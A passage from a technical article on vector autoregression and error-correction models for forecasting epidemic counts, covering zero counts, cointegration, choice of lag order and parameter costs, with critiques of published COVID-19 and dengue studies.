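Some zeros mean that nobody published a figure. From July 2021, Massachusetts reported no cases at weekends and on holidays, then added them to the next working day's figure, and California did the same from April 2022. Reich and colleagues had chosen their models on earlier data, in which zeros were very rare, and the models did much worse once the weekend zeros began. They therefore spread each catch-up figure over the gap, so that 0, 0 and 900 become 300, 300 and 300. They also smoothed the cases and then chose their models again, which they acknowledge as a limitation because they had already seen the test period. A forecaster working on a Sunday cannot yet correct that weekend's zeros this way, because Monday's figure is not available.

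Other zeros are real, and these can prevent estimation. The least-squares formula inverts the matrix $\sum Z_{t-1}Z_{t-1}'$, built from the constant and all the lagged values. If a region had no deaths in the training period, the rows for lagged deaths contain only zeros, so the matrix has no inverse and any weight on lagged deaths fits the data equally well. The same happens if the count is 1 every day, because its lags are then copies of the constant.

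A series that is almost constant is more treacherous, because the software returns an answer. The standard error of the weight on a regressor $x$ is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{(1-R^2)\sum_t (x_t-\bar x)^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the innovation and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in $x$ that the other regressors explain. Suppose that a region has one death on each of two days out of 300, and that $R^2$ is zero. The standard error is then $0.71\sigma$, compared with $0.12\sigma$ if there had been a death on half of the days. The weight depends entirely on what happened after those two days. If cases jumped both times by chance, the model will predict a far larger jump when a real wave brings ten deaths in a day. A high $R^2$ does similar damage when two indicators move almost in step.

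*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) left VARs out of its comparison of forecasting models for this reason. Each of its 40 datasets tracks one disease across many regions. Zeros make up more than 60% of the values in five of them and less than 5% in 13. To reduce the zeros, a modeller can merge small regions, use weekly totals or drop the sparse series. Berta and colleagues kept only periods with more than five intensive-care patients, which ended their series for the Veneto region on 1 June 2020.

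### Cointegration and the error correction model

Differencing also discards the levels. Suppose one hospital system has 1,000 ward patients and 80 in intensive care, and another has 1,000 and 120. If none of these counts has changed lately, a VAR in differences makes the same growth forecast for both systems. But if intensive care normally holds a tenth as many patients as the wards, one would expect the intensive care count to rise in the first system and fall in the second.

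Two series are *cointegrated* if each wanders without a fixed mean but some weighted combination of them is stationary. Here the combination is the logarithm of intensive-care patients minus the logarithm of ward patients. The model that uses it, the *vector error correction model* (VECM), is a VAR in levels with its terms rearranged. Start with two lags:

$$y_t = \nu + A_1y_{t-1} + A_2y_{t-2} + e_t$$

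Write $\Delta y_t$ for the change $y_t-y_{t-1}$. Subtracting $y_{t-1}$ from both sides, and replacing $y_{t-2}$ with $y_{t-1}-\Delta y_{t-1}$, gives

$$\Delta y_t = \nu + \underbrace{(A_1+A_2-I)}_{\Pi}\,y_{t-1} - A_2\,\Delta y_{t-1} + e_t$$

So far this is the same model, and more lags only add more past changes. What matters is $\Pi$, the matrix of weights on the previous levels. If the levels wander but their changes are stationary, the left side is stationary, so $\Pi y_{t-1}$ must be stationary too. With two series there are three possibilities:

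- $\Pi$ is zero. No combination of the levels is stationary, and a VAR in differences is correct.
- $\Pi$ has full rank, meaning that its rows are not multiples of each other. Both series were stationary all along, and a VAR in levels is correct.
- $\Pi$ has rank one, so it factors into $\alpha\beta'$. The row $\beta'$ defines the stationary combination, and the column $\alpha$ gives the speed at which each series responds when that combination is away from its usual value.

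In the first hospital system, intensive care has 80 patients when the long-run relation implies 100, a gap of −0.22 in logs. Suppose that $\alpha$ is −0.2 for intensive care and zero for the wards, and that past changes have no effect. The gap then shrinks by a fifth each day. The forecast is 84 patients tomorrow and 95 in a week, while a VAR in differences forecasts 80 throughout. Adding lags to the differenced model helps only partly, since no fixed number of past changes adds up to the level.

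The correction makes forecasts worse if the relation has shifted. Suppose a new treatment lowers the usual number of intensive care patients from 10% to 7% of the number on wards. With 1,000 ward patients and a steady 70 in intensive care, the VECM will keep forecasting a rise towards 100 until enough new data change its estimates. A differenced model would correctly forecast no change because it doesn't use the old ratio.

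### Why the tests say little in short records

Formal tests are meant to determine whether a series is stationary or behaves like a random walk. The usual one for a single series, the augmented Dickey–Fuller test, regresses the change in the series on its previous level and on earlier changes. The coefficient on the previous level is zero if the series behaves like a random walk and negative if it is stationary. The test assumes a random walk unless the data clearly contradict it.

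Unit-root tests rarely identify a persistent series as stationary when the record is short. Take a stationary daily series with an autoregressive weight of 0.95, so that about half of any disturbance remains after two weeks. The test regresses each day's change on the previous day's level, and the true coefficient is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05. With 100 days of data, the standard error is about 0.03, which puts the true value less than two standard errors below zero. Rejecting a unit root at the 5% level requires an estimate about 2.9 standard errors below zero, so the test will usually fail to detect that the series is stationary.

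Testing for cointegration is harder, because the modeller must first estimate the combination of series, and the estimate tends to be whichever combination looks most stable in the sample. Two series that rise and fall in the same wave will look related even if their ratio is about to change. A longer record contains more waves, but also more changes in testing and treatment, which can alter the relation that the standard tests assume is constant.

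Berta and colleagues treated their series as non-stationary without running unit-root tests, and judged the model by its forecasts. They argued that such tests do not suit a joint model, and that the steady slowdown in growth at the start of the outbreak would probably distort the results.

### Intensive care in Lombardy

*A bivariate prediction approach for adapting the health care system response* (Berta, Paruolo and colleagues, 2020) applied a vector error correction model (VECM) to the logarithms of two daily counts from Lombardy, Italy, from 24 February to 5 April 2020. The counts were patients in intensive care and other patients in hospital with COVID-19 symptoms. The model had four lags and forecast seven days ahead. In the data to 29 March, 10% more ward patients was associated with about 7% more intensive care patients, and the intensive care series corrected 28% of its deviation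 from this relationship each day.

The four fitted variants differed in where they allowed a constant or a trend. The benchmark was a random walk, which forecasts no change from today's number. The errors below are mean absolute errors in logs, so 0.04 is an error of roughly 4% in the number of patients.

| Week forecast | Best variant | Other three variants | Best variant's error ÷ random walk's |
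|---|---|---|---|
| 9–15 March | 0.04 | 0.34–0.64 | 0.10 |
| 16–22 March | 0.01 | 0.04–0.09 | 0.06 |
| 23–29 March | 0.05 | 0.06–0.08 | 0.55 |
| 30 March–5 April | 0.04 | 0.05–0.06 | 3.26 |

Berta and colleagues concluded that two weeks of data are enough for reliable forecasts, but they identified the best variant each week only after seeing the outcome. A manager would have had to choose one in advance, and over the four weeks the best variant in one week was never the best in the next. In the first week, an unlucky choice would have given a forecast that was wrong by a factor of almost two. In the last week, when intensive care had levelled off, every variant did worse than assuming no change.

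The same four researchers ran a longer and stricter test in the working paper cited above, with data to early August 2020. It covers four Italian regions, Scotland and Paris, and follows two variants throughout instead of choosing the better one each week. The more flexible variant had a smaller error than the random walk in 71 of 104 weekly forecasts, and the simpler one in 62. With only two or three weeks of data, the flexible variant had the smaller error in just 2 of 12 forecasts, and Berta and colleagues call the early performance "rather poor". This contradicts the claim about two weeks of data.

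The long-run relation was not very stable either. The working paper allows its trend to break, and Lombardy needed four breaks in about five months. Neither study shows that ward patients improved the forecasts, because neither includes a model that uses only past intensive care numbers, and a random walk is easy to beat while numbers are climbing steeply.

### Hospital patients around Charlotte

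Nguyen, Turk and McWilliams (2021), in *Forecasting COVID-19 Hospital Census*, made the comparison that the Italian studies lack. They forecast the number of COVID-19 patients in 11 hospitals and a virtual hospital run by the Atrium Health system around Charlotte, North Carolina. Their second series was daily new cases in the 11 surrounding counties. The data cover the 205 days from 15 May to 5 December 2020.

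They took the logarithm of cases. For patients, they used a modified logarithm that keeps every forecast below 1,000, a ceiling the health system had set. The VECM had seven lags, one long-run relation and six weekday terms in each equation. The Johansen trace test, a standard test for cointegration, supported the relation at the 1% level. The Dickey–Fuller test on the estimated gap gave weaker support, rejecting a random walk only at the 10% level.

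In the equation for patients, every recent change in cases has a negative estimated weight, but the error correction term gives the level of cases a positive weight of 0.101. The negative weights on the changes spread this positive weight over the past week. When the derivation above is reversed to write the equation in levels, the largest weights are 0.035 on yesterday's cases and 0.037 on cases seven days ago, and only one of the seven weights is negative. The model therefore responds to something like a weekly average of cases.

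Nguyen and colleagues made a seven-day forecast from each of 166 successive days between June and November. Their joint model's mean absolute percentage errors had a median of 5.9% and a 95th percentile of 13.4%, against 6.6% and 14.3% for an ARIMA model of the patient numbers alone. With 300 patients in hospital, the difference in medians is about two patients. Successive forecasts share six of their seven target days, so the 166 tests contain only about 24 separate weeks. The lags and the long-run relation had also been chosen using the whole record, including the test dates. The result therefore favours the joint model only slightly, and without a VAR in differences for comparison, it is unclear whether the long-run relation produced the improvement.

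Reich and colleagues later asked a similar question in Massachusetts and California, but used new hospital admissions instead of the number of patients in hospital, and no error correction term. They found that including cases brought small and inconsistent benefits. Their data run to July 2022, by which time home tests had changed which infections were officially counted. Nguyen and colleagues had warned that a change in testing could shift the long-run relation.

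## How is the number of lags chosen?

A model whose lag order $p$ is too small misses slow effects, such as deaths two weeks after admission, and one whose lag order is too large overfits. Every added lag reduces the residual variance in the training data, even if it has no predictive value, so modellers choose $p$ by penalising the number of weights or by comparing forecasts of later data.

### Information criteria

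An *information criterion* adds a penalty for parameters to a measure of fit, and the modeller chooses the lag order with the lowest total. Fit is measured by the determinant of the residual covariance matrix, $|\hat\Sigma_p|$. If the residuals of different series are uncorrelated, this is the product of their variances, and correlation makes it smaller. With $m = Kp+1$ weights in each equation, including the constant, the five common criteria are

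$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{AIC}(p) &= \ln|\hat\Sigma_p| + \frac{2}{T}\,pK^2\\
\mathrm{HQ}(p) &= \ln|\hat\Sigma_p| + \frac{2\ln\ln T}{T}\,pK^2\\
\mathrm{BIC}(p) &= \ln|\hat\Sigma_p| + \frac{\ln T}{T}\,pK^2\\
\mathrm{FPE}(p) &= \left(\frac{T+m}{T-m}\right)^{K}|\hat\Sigma_p|\\
\mathrm{AICc}(p) &= \ln|\hat\Sigma_p| + \frac{K(T+m)}{T-m-K-1}
\end{aligned}
$$

The final prediction error (FPE) estimates the determinant of the one-step forecast error covariance on new data, including the error from estimating the weights. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) estimates how far the model's predicted distribution is from the true one, measured by Kullback–Leibler information. The two almost always agree in long records, but in short records AIC is biased towards large models. Hurvich and Tsai (1993) derived AICc to remove most of that bias in *A Corrected Akaike Information Criterion for Vector Autoregressive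 Model Selection*.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and the Hannan–Quinn criterion (HQ) are designed to find the true lag order. BIC approximates the order with the highest posterior probability, while HQ uses a penalty that grows with the length of the record about as slowly as possible while still excluding superfluous lags. Both are *consistent*, meaning that if the data come from a stable VAR with a fixed number of lags, the probability of choosing that number approaches 1 as the record grows. Consistency is less useful for an epidemic, where delays change and no fixed lag order is true.

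The table gives the amount by which one more lag must lower the log determinant for each criterion to improve, with three series.

| Criterion | 300 days, 2nd lag | 300 days, 8th lag | 41 weeks, 2nd lag | 41 weeks, 4th lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| FPE | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| AICc | 0.064 | 0.072 | 0.71 | 1.08 |
| HQ | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| BIC | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

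A fall of 0.060 means the determinant shrinks by about 6%, as it would if each of the three residual variances shrank by about 2%. BIC requires each variance to shrink by about 5.5%.

With three series and 300 days of data, a useless lag lowers the log determinant by about 0.03 on average, because its nine weights fit some of the noise. AIC requires a drop twice as large, which a useless lag produces by chance about 3.5% of the time. With a single series the figure is 16%, so AIC can choose too many lags even in a very long record. *Order Selection in Vector Autoregression by Mean Square Information Criterion* (Hellstern and Shojaie, 2025) reports that the problem becomes negligible with more than five series.

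In short records, AIC tends to choose too many lags. With three series and 41 usable weeks, each useless lag from the seventh onwards lowers the log determinant of the residual covariance matrix by more than AIC's penalty of about 0.44, on average, so AIC tends to keep improving as the modeller adds useless lags. De Waele and Broersen (2002), in *Finite sample effects in vector autoregressive modeling*, also identify small samples as an important reason why AIC chooses too many lags. AICc avoids this because its penalty rises steeply as the number of coefficients per equation approaches the number of observations.

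Ivanov and Kilian (2001) note in *A Practitioner's Guide to Lag Order Selection for Vector Autoregressions* that with at least 16 observations, BIC never selects more lags than HQ, and HQ never selects more than AIC. This ordering holds only if every candidate model is fitted to the same dates, so a search up to eight lags has to set aside the first eight values even for the one-lag model.

### Dengue in Bangladesh

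Hossain, Sultana and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of effects of meteorological variables on dengue incidence in Bangladesh*, fitted a VAR to monthly dengue cases, temperature, rainfall and humidity from 2012 to 2020. In their published results for zero to eight lags, AIC and FPE were lowest at five lags, HQ at four and BIC at zero.

Differencing and the eight lags leave 99 of the 108 months for estimation. With four series, each added lag improves the score only if it lowers the log determinant of the residual covariance matrix by more than 0.32 for AIC, 0.49 for HQ and 0.74 for BIC.

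| Lag added | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in log determinant | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

No lag reaches BIC's threshold. The second lag alone falls short of HQ's threshold, but the second, third and fourth lags together exceed three times that threshold, so HQ selects four lags. The fifth lag meets only the AIC and FPE thresholds. Hossain and colleagues did not report AICc, but it would have selected four lags, because the fifth produces a smaller fall than the 0.55 that AICc requires.

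These differences affect the study's main result. Hossain and colleagues used five lags and found that rainfall helps predict dengue, but BIC selected zero lags, which leaves no terms in the model linking past rainfall to dengue.

Hossain and colleagues interpreted the five lags to mean that the weather of the previous five months affects dengue. However, the only weather term significant at the 5% level in the dengue equation was the previous month's rainfall. An information criterion scores all four equations together, so the longer lags may have been selected because they fit the seasonal patterns in temperature, rainfall and humidity. The dengue series is also a weak basis for choosing lags because they did not take logarithms, and a single month, August 2019, had 52,636 of the 127,693 cases in nine years.

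### Long lags or short ones

Economists have mostly argued for long lags when the purpose is to estimate impulse responses. *Impulse response analysis in vector autoregressions with unknown lag order* (2001) found that using too few lags harmed the estimates much more than using too many. Models with too few lags often understated the series' responses to one another, and their confidence intervals could be misleadingly narrow. AIC therefore compared well with BIC and HQ, contrary to the usual advice. The paper extends this argument to long-run forecasts, which also require applying the model's equations many times.

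Ivanov and Kilian tested the criteria on 180 simulated settings based on published economic models, again judging them by the accuracy of impulse responses. With 240 to 600 monthly observations, AIC did best overall. With quarterly data, BIC did best up to 120 observations and HQ beyond that. At 80 observations, the mean squared error with BIC was up to 55% lower than with AIC.

In the monthly models with 240 observations, all three criteria tended to choose too few lags, but the resulting impulse responses were slightly more accurate than those from the true lag order. Estimating a distant lag with a small weight can add more error than including it removes. Ivanov and Kilian warn that their results may not apply to forecasting.

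Ozcicek and McMillin, in *Lag Length Selection in Vector Autoregressive Models*, compared AIC and BIC on data simulated from two-series models of the American economy, using 126 quarterly observations to select the lags. When the true model had eight lags on both series, AIC selected the right number 37% of the time, while BIC selected a single lag 58% of the time. Yet the mean squared error of forecasts up to three quarters ahead was only about 2% higher with BIC. In the worst of the four designs, it was 7% higher for one of the two series. The impulse responses differed far more, with errors under BIC ranging from about half to almost five times those under AIC.

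In *The sensitivity of VAR forecasts to alternative lag structures*, Hafer and Sheehan (1989) found that economic VARs with relatively short lags tended to forecast more accurately than those with longer lags.

It is unclear which of these results applies to a daily epidemic model. An iterated daily VAR applies its equations 14 times to make a two-week forecast, so the warning about long-run forecasts may be relevant even over this short period. The delay from admission to death is another reason to use long lags. But a short epidemic record contains few waves, which makes the weights on distant lags even harder to estimate than in the economic data.

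Choosing the number of lags is difficult partly because a standard VAR uses the same number for every series. Forecasting admissions might require only a few days of past admissions but two weeks of past cases. Nicholson, Wilms and colleagues (2014) argue that a single low lag order for all series makes forecasts worse, and propose a penalty that lets the number of lags differ. Ozcicek and McMillin tried a simpler version, which computes AIC or BIC for every combination of lag lengths. With three series and up to eight lags on each, there are 512 models to compare. The forecasts were about as good as those from ordinary AIC.

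### The mean square information criterion

Hellstern and Shojaie proposed a new criterion in November 2025 and tested it on COVID-19 data. It uses the sum of the residual variances, the *trace* of $\hat\Sigma_p$, instead of the log determinant. In theory, the expected squared error of a one-step forecast falls until the model has the true number of lags, then stays flat because only unpredictable innovations remain. In a sample, the error keeps falling as extra lags fit noise, and Hellstern and Shojaie use this further decline to set the penalty.

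The modeller first picks a maximum order, $p_{\max}$, that should exceed the true one. Any improvement between $p_{\max}$ and $2p_{\max}$ lags is then presumably noise, and the average improvement per lag is

$$\mathrm{MD} = \left|\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma_{p_{\max}}) - \mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma_{2p_{\max}})}{p_{\max}}\right|$$

The mean square information criterion (MIC) multiplies this by a factor that depends on the number of observations $n$ and the number of series:

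$$\mathrm{MIC}(p) = \mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma_p) + \mathrm{MD}\sqrt{\frac{n}{K^2\ln n}}\;p$$

With three series and 300 days, the factor is 2.4, so each lag has to reduce the error by 2.4 times the typical noise. The method does not assume normally distributed innovations, but it requires a model with twice the maximum number of lags. For a maximum of 30, that model has 180 lag weights per equation, estimated from 240 usable days. Unlike the choice based on the determinant, the choice based on the trace also depends on the units, so the modeller should standardise the series first. Otherwise cases, which have the largest variance, will outweigh deaths.

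In simulations with one to ten series and 250 to 5,000 observations, MIC was better than AIC, BIC and HQ at finding the true number of lags when there were many series with independent innovations. It was worse in small samples when the innovations were correlated, as they probably are for cases and admissions.

One simulation used a three-series process with two true lags and a mean that switched after every tenth of the record. With 5,000 observations, AIC, BIC and HQ never selected the right order, while MIC became more accurate as the record grew. Epidemic series also shift. However, these simulations tested how well each criterion recovered the true order, and a forecaster might do better with more lags than that, because the extra lags help the model follow a mean that has moved.

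Hellstern and Shojaie then forecast daily cases, hospital admissions and deaths in New York City, using 1,592 days of data from 29 February 2020 to 8 July 2024. They differenced the counts and allowed up to 30 lags. They chose the lag order using the first 80% of the record and tested one-day-ahead forecasts on the rest, which began in late August 2023.

| | AIC | BIC | HQ | MIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
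| Lags chosen | 30 | 24 | 30 | 8 |
| Forecast error | 1.334 | 1.301 | 1.334 | 1.036 |

The eight-lag model's error was 20% lower than that of the model chosen by BIC and 22% lower than that of the other two, but none of the four models beat a forecast of no change. The errors are mean squared errors divided by each series' variance over the test period. Daily changes average close to zero over ten months, so a forecast of no change would have scored about 1.

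AIC and HQ also selected the largest order tested, which suggests that they would have selected a higher one if it had been available. One likely reason is the weekly reporting pattern. Without day-of-week terms, a VAR can reproduce that pattern only through its lags, and each further week of lags improves the estimate a little. Another likely reason is that the counts were not in logarithms, so the huge Omicron wave of early 2022 dominated the fit. The result is good evidence against using 30 lags in this model, but it doesn't show that the model is useful with eight.

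The number of lags matters less in some other data. Hellstern and Shojaie also forecast the daily volatility of 16 stock indices. The criteria selected between two and nine lags, but the errors differed by less than 4%.

### Twenty-nine lags in the Gulf

Rajab, Kamalov and Cherukuri (2022), in *Forecasting COVID-19*, fitted VARs to daily cases and deaths in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. They took a seven-day moving average of each series, differenced it and calculated AIC for up to 33 lags. Using AIC and plots of the correlations, they chose 29 lags for the UAE and Saudi Arabia and 28 for Kuwait. They attributed these lag lengths to a delay of about 30 days between cases and deaths. In the UAE, for example, cases peaked in late January 2021 and deaths in late February.

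The moving average could produce the same lag orders without any such delay. Let $x_t$ be the daily count and $z_t$ the daily change in its seven-day average. Six of the seven days in successive averages are the same and cancel out, which leaves

$$z_t = \frac{x_t - x_{t-7}}{7}$$

Suppose that $x_t$ is a random walk with unpredictable daily changes $u_t$. Then $z_t$ is the average of the last seven changes, and

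$$z_t = z_{t-1} + \frac{u_t - u_{t-7}}{7}$$

To forecast $z_t$, the model needs to know $u_{t-7}$, the change that is about to drop out of the average. It never observes this directly. The same equation a week earlier gives $u_{t-7} = 7(z_{t-7} - z_{t-8}) + u_{t-14}$, which requires the change from a week before that, and so on. Repeated substitution gives

$$z_t = z_{t-1} - z_{t-7} + z_{t-8} - z_{t-14} + z_{t-15} - z_{t-21} + z_{t-22} - \dots + \frac{u_t}{7}$$

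The weights are all 1 or −1, so they don't shrink at longer lags. A model with a finite number of lags can only approximate this, and it improves mainly when it includes another full week of lags. The table compares the theoretical variance of the model's forecast error, as a multiple of the lowest possible value, with the AIC that Rajab and colleagues published for the UAE.

| Lags | Error variance, smoothed random walk | Published AIC, UAE |
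|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | 5.693 |
| 1 | 1.86 | 4.911 |
| 7 | 1.75 | 4.624 |
| 8 | 1.43 | 4.436 |
| 14 | 1.40 | 4.198 |
| 15 | 1.29 | 4.081 |
| 21 | 1.27 | 4.019 |
| 22 | 1.21 | 3.977 |
| 28 | 1.21 | 3.997 |
| 29 | 1.17 | 3.951 |

Most of the improvement in the published AIC after the first lag comes at lags 7–8, 14–15, 21–22 and 29, with one other clear drop at lag 10. If the counts followed a pure random walk, the AIC would improve at lags 8, 15, 22 and 29. Independent reporting noise in the counts could explain the improvements one day earlier, because smoothing and differencing that noise gives weights at exactly lags 7, 14, 21 and 28.

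Smoothing could even explain the final choice of lags. Suppose a two-series VAR were fitted to two unrelated random walks, smoothed and differenced, over the 316 usable days that Rajab and colleagues' training period would leave. By a standard approximation, the average AIC would be lowest at 29 lags and almost as low at 22.

A 30-day delay would explain an improvement near lag 30, but not the earlier ones at weekly intervals. Both explanations could be partly true, since the cross-correlation between cases and deaths in the UAE stood out at lag 29. Fitting the model to unsmoothed counts with day-of-week terms would help distinguish between them. Rajab and colleagues took the similar orders in three countries as a sign that the approach would work elsewhere, but they had smoothed the data from all three with the same seven-day average.

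Their forecasts for the UAE had a mean absolute percentage error of 0.35% for daily cases and 0.0017% for the cumulative total in a single ten-day test, from 11 to 20 March 2021. The daily error averages 7.45 cases, which is plausible only for the smoothed series. The first day's seven-day average includes six days that were already known when the forecast began, and across the ten days about 30% of the values in the averages were already known.

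The percentage error for the cumulative total is small because the total is large. The UAE Ministry of Health and Prevention's *UAE announces 2,018 new COVID-19 cases, 2,651 recoveries, 4 deaths* (2021) gives a total of 430,313 on 16 March, and 7.45 divided by 430,313 is 0.0017%. Even a 10% error in the daily forecast would have been only 0.05% of the total.

A very crude forecast also does well on this measure. On 10 March, the last day of training, the UAE reported 2,204 new cases and a total of 417,909 (Mansoor, 2021, *Covid-19 update*). Assuming 2,204 new cases every day gives a total of 439,949 on 20 March, ten days later. That is 0.3% above the actual total of 438,638, calculated from the next day's count (Mansoor, 2021, *UAE reports 1,717 Covid-19 cases, 5 deaths*). Rajab and colleagues compared their result with published errors of 0.128% to 5.9% for cumulative totals, most of them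 from early 2020, when totals were smaller and growing faster.

Rajab and colleagues also tested a single-series model with 30 lags on the same data. Its error for the UAE total was 0.0063%, or about 27 cases a day, compared with 7 for the two-series model. That favours the two-series model, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one country and ten overlapping averages. The comparison also doesn't show whether 29 lags were better than eight, because they did not report forecasts from shorter VARs.

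### Rolling validation

Modellers can also choose the number of lags by testing forecasts. In *rolling validation*, they test each candidate on forecasts of data it was not fitted to, moving the forecast start date forward each time. They choose the number of lags with the lowest average error and refit that model to the whole record. For example, with 300 days of data, a modeller might compare 3, 7, 14 and 21 lags on two-week forecasts of admissions, starting from day 150 and moving ahead a week at a time.

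Choosing the number of lags by out-of-sample forecast error can test models at the horizon and on the indicator that matter to a hospital, whereas information criteria measure one-step fit across all the series. The test can also use the data as they stood at the time of each forecast, so a model scores worse if it relies too heavily on incomplete recent counts.

The main disadvantage is that a short record contains few separate tests. The last 150 days of that example contain only ten non-overlapping two-week periods and perhaps one peak. The lag order that happened to predict that peak will probably be chosen. The early fits also use only half the data, so they may lead to fewer lags than the full record could support.

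Choosing the order with a single train-test split is even less reliable. Hellstern and Shojaie fitted models to the first 70% of each simulated record and selected the order with the lowest error on the rest. This was generally worse than MIC at finding the true order, though they did not compare the resulting forecasts.

Validation can itself lead to overfitting if the modeller tries enough candidates. Suppose that 20 models are equally good, and that chance moves each one's average validation error by about 5% in either direction. If those chance errors are independent, the model with the lowest validation error will appear about 9% better than it is. Models fitted to the same data tend to make similar errors, and if the chance errors have a correlation of 0.8, this overstatement falls to about 4%. That is still as large as many of the differences between lag orders in the studies above.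 The number of candidates also grows quickly when modellers vary the transformation and smoothing as well as the lags. Reich and colleagues, for instance, compared 56 specifications.

The winning model's validation error is therefore too optimistic an estimate of its future error. To get a fair estimate, the modeller can keep a final stretch of data out of the selection, or repeat the whole selection at every forecast origin using only earlier data. The second approach tests the selection procedure rather than one selected model, and it wastes less of a short record.

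Neither approach makes the choice of lags more stable. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes adding *bagging* to do this. The modeller creates many artificial records by resampling the original, selects and fits a model on each, and averages the forecasts. For an epidemic series, the resampling has to keep blocks of neighbouring days together. It also cannot create a kind of wave that the original record lacks.

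## How many parameters does the model have, and what do they cost with a few hundred days of data?

A VAR with three indicators and 14 daily lags has 129 coefficients. Least squares estimates each of them with some error, which adds to the forecast error caused by the innovations.

### Counting the coefficients

With $K$ series and $p$ lags, each equation has $Kp+1$ coefficients, one for each lag of each series plus a constant. The $K$ equations together have $K(Kp+1)$ coefficients. The covariance matrix of the innovations adds $K(K+1)/2$ parameters, a variance for each series and a covariance for each pair.

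| Series | Lags | Coefficients per equation | Coefficients in all equations | Variances and covariances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 15 | 30 | 3 |
| 2 | 14 | 29 | 58 | 3 |
| 2 | 21 | 43 | 86 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 22 | 66 | 6 |
| 3 | 14 | 43 | 129 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 | 64 | 192 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | 36 | 180 | 15 |
| 5 | 14 | 71 | 355 | 15 |
| 5 | 21 | 106 | 530 | 15 |

The total number of coefficients grows in proportion to the number of lags, but roughly with the square of the number of series. Going from two series to five at 14 lags gives 2.5 times as much data but six times as many coefficients. Day-of-week terms would add six more coefficients to each equation.

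*Penalized Estimation and Forecasting of Multiple Subject Intensive Longitudinal Data* (2020) gives the example of a model with ten series and one lag, which already has 100 weights and 45 covariances, and warns that many of the relationships in such a model are likely to be spurious. Epidemic data can easily exceed ten series, because agencies break them down by region and age. Three indicators in each of seven regions make 21 series, and a model of them with seven lags needs 148 coefficients per equation, or 3,108 in total. *Identification, estimation, and robust inference of structural autoregressions for multidimensional data* (van der Sluis, 2026) plots how the parameter count of an unrestricted model "explodes" for data with several such breakdowns, even without any lags.

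Least squares has no unique solution if an equation has more coefficients than there are usable days. With five series and 21 lags, each equation has 106 coefficients, including the intercept. Fitting the model therefore takes at least 106 usable days plus the 21 that serve only as lags, which is more than four months of data. With exactly 106 usable days, the model would reproduce every value it was fitted to and be useless for forecasting.

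### What each coefficient costs

Suppose that the model is correct, and write $m$ for $Kp+1$. The error of a one-step forecast has two parts:

$$y_{T+1}-\hat y_{T+1} = e_{T+1} + (B-\hat B)Z_T$$

Here $B$ contains the true coefficients, $\hat B$ the estimates, and $Z_T$ the constant and the latest values of every series. The two parts are uncorrelated, because the new innovation arrives after the data that produced the estimates. In the equation for a series with innovation variance $\sigma^2$, the second part has variance

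$$\sigma^2\, Z_T'\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} Z_{t-1}Z_{t-1}'\Big)^{-1}Z_T$$

This depends on how unusual the latest values are. Averaged over the days in the training data, the expression that multiplies $\sigma^2$ is exactly $m/T$, because the sum over those days is the trace of an $m\times m$ identity matrix. On a typical day, then, each coefficient adds about $\sigma^2/T$ to the squared forecast error, which comes to

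$$\sigma^2\,\frac{T+Kp+1}{T}$$

In the training data the effect is the reverse. Each coefficient lets the model fit a little more noise, which lowers the average squared residual by about $\sigma^2/T$. The ratio of out-of-sample to in-sample squared error is therefore

$$\frac{T+Kp+1}{T-Kp-1}$$

With three series and 300 usable days, the two formulas give:

| Lags | Coefficients per equation | Squared error ÷ error with known coefficients | Squared error ÷ training error |
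|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 22 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| 14 | 43 | 1.14 | 1.33 |
| 21 | 64 | 1.21 | 1.54 |

Taking square roots shows that the 14-lag model's typical forecast error is about 7% larger than it would be with known coefficients, and 16% larger than its typical error on the training data. With five series and 21 lags, the ratios in the table would be 1.35 and 2.09. *Estimation of Vector Autoregressive Processes*, a chapter of Lütkepohl's 2005 textbook, derives the first formula and applies it to three quarterly series with eight lags and 52 usable quarters. The squared error in that example is 48% higher than with known coefficients.

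The same formula shows how much a second and third indicator must contribute. A model of admissions alone with 14 lags has 15 coefficients, so its squared error is 1.05 times the innovation variance. Adding cases and deaths raises that factor to 1.14. The joint model will forecast tomorrow's admissions better only if the two extra series reduce the innovation variance by more than 8%. This threshold is 4% with seven lags and 12% with 21. Clark and McCracken (2012), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*, distinguish forecast accuracy with the true coefficients from accuracy with estimated ones. A joint model can forecast better than the smaller model if the true coefficients are known, but worse when they have to be estimated.

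### What the formulas assume

The formulas assume a stable model with enough lags, fixed coefficients, and independent innovations with constant variance. The textbook derivation also assumes that the estimation data are separate from the series being forecast, although in practice they are usually the same. The textbook cites *Properties of Predictors for Multivariate Autoregressive Models with Estimated Parameters* (Samaranayake and Hasza, 1988) for a proof that the approximation still holds when the same data are used for both.

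The number of usable days must also be large compared with the number of coefficients. Broersen (2009) points out that large-sample theory for VARs hides differences that matter in practice. If the lagged values were independent draws from a normal distribution, the exact average inflation would be

$$\frac{(T+1)(T-2)}{T(T-m-1)}$$

For three series and 300 days, this gives 1.17 at 14 lags and 1.27 at 21 lags, compared with 1.14 and 1.21 from the simpler formula. Lagged epidemic counts are not independent draws, but the comparison suggests that the simpler formula is too optimistic for large models.

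Estimating the coefficients adds more error to forecasts on unusual days, when forecasts matter most. In a model with one lagged series and a constant, it adds $(1+z^2)\sigma^2/T$ to the expected squared error, where $z$ is the latest value's distance from its average in standard deviations. This averages $2\sigma^2/T$, but reaches $10\sigma^2/T$ when cases are growing faster than ever before and $z$ is 3.

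### Why epidemic forecasts do worse

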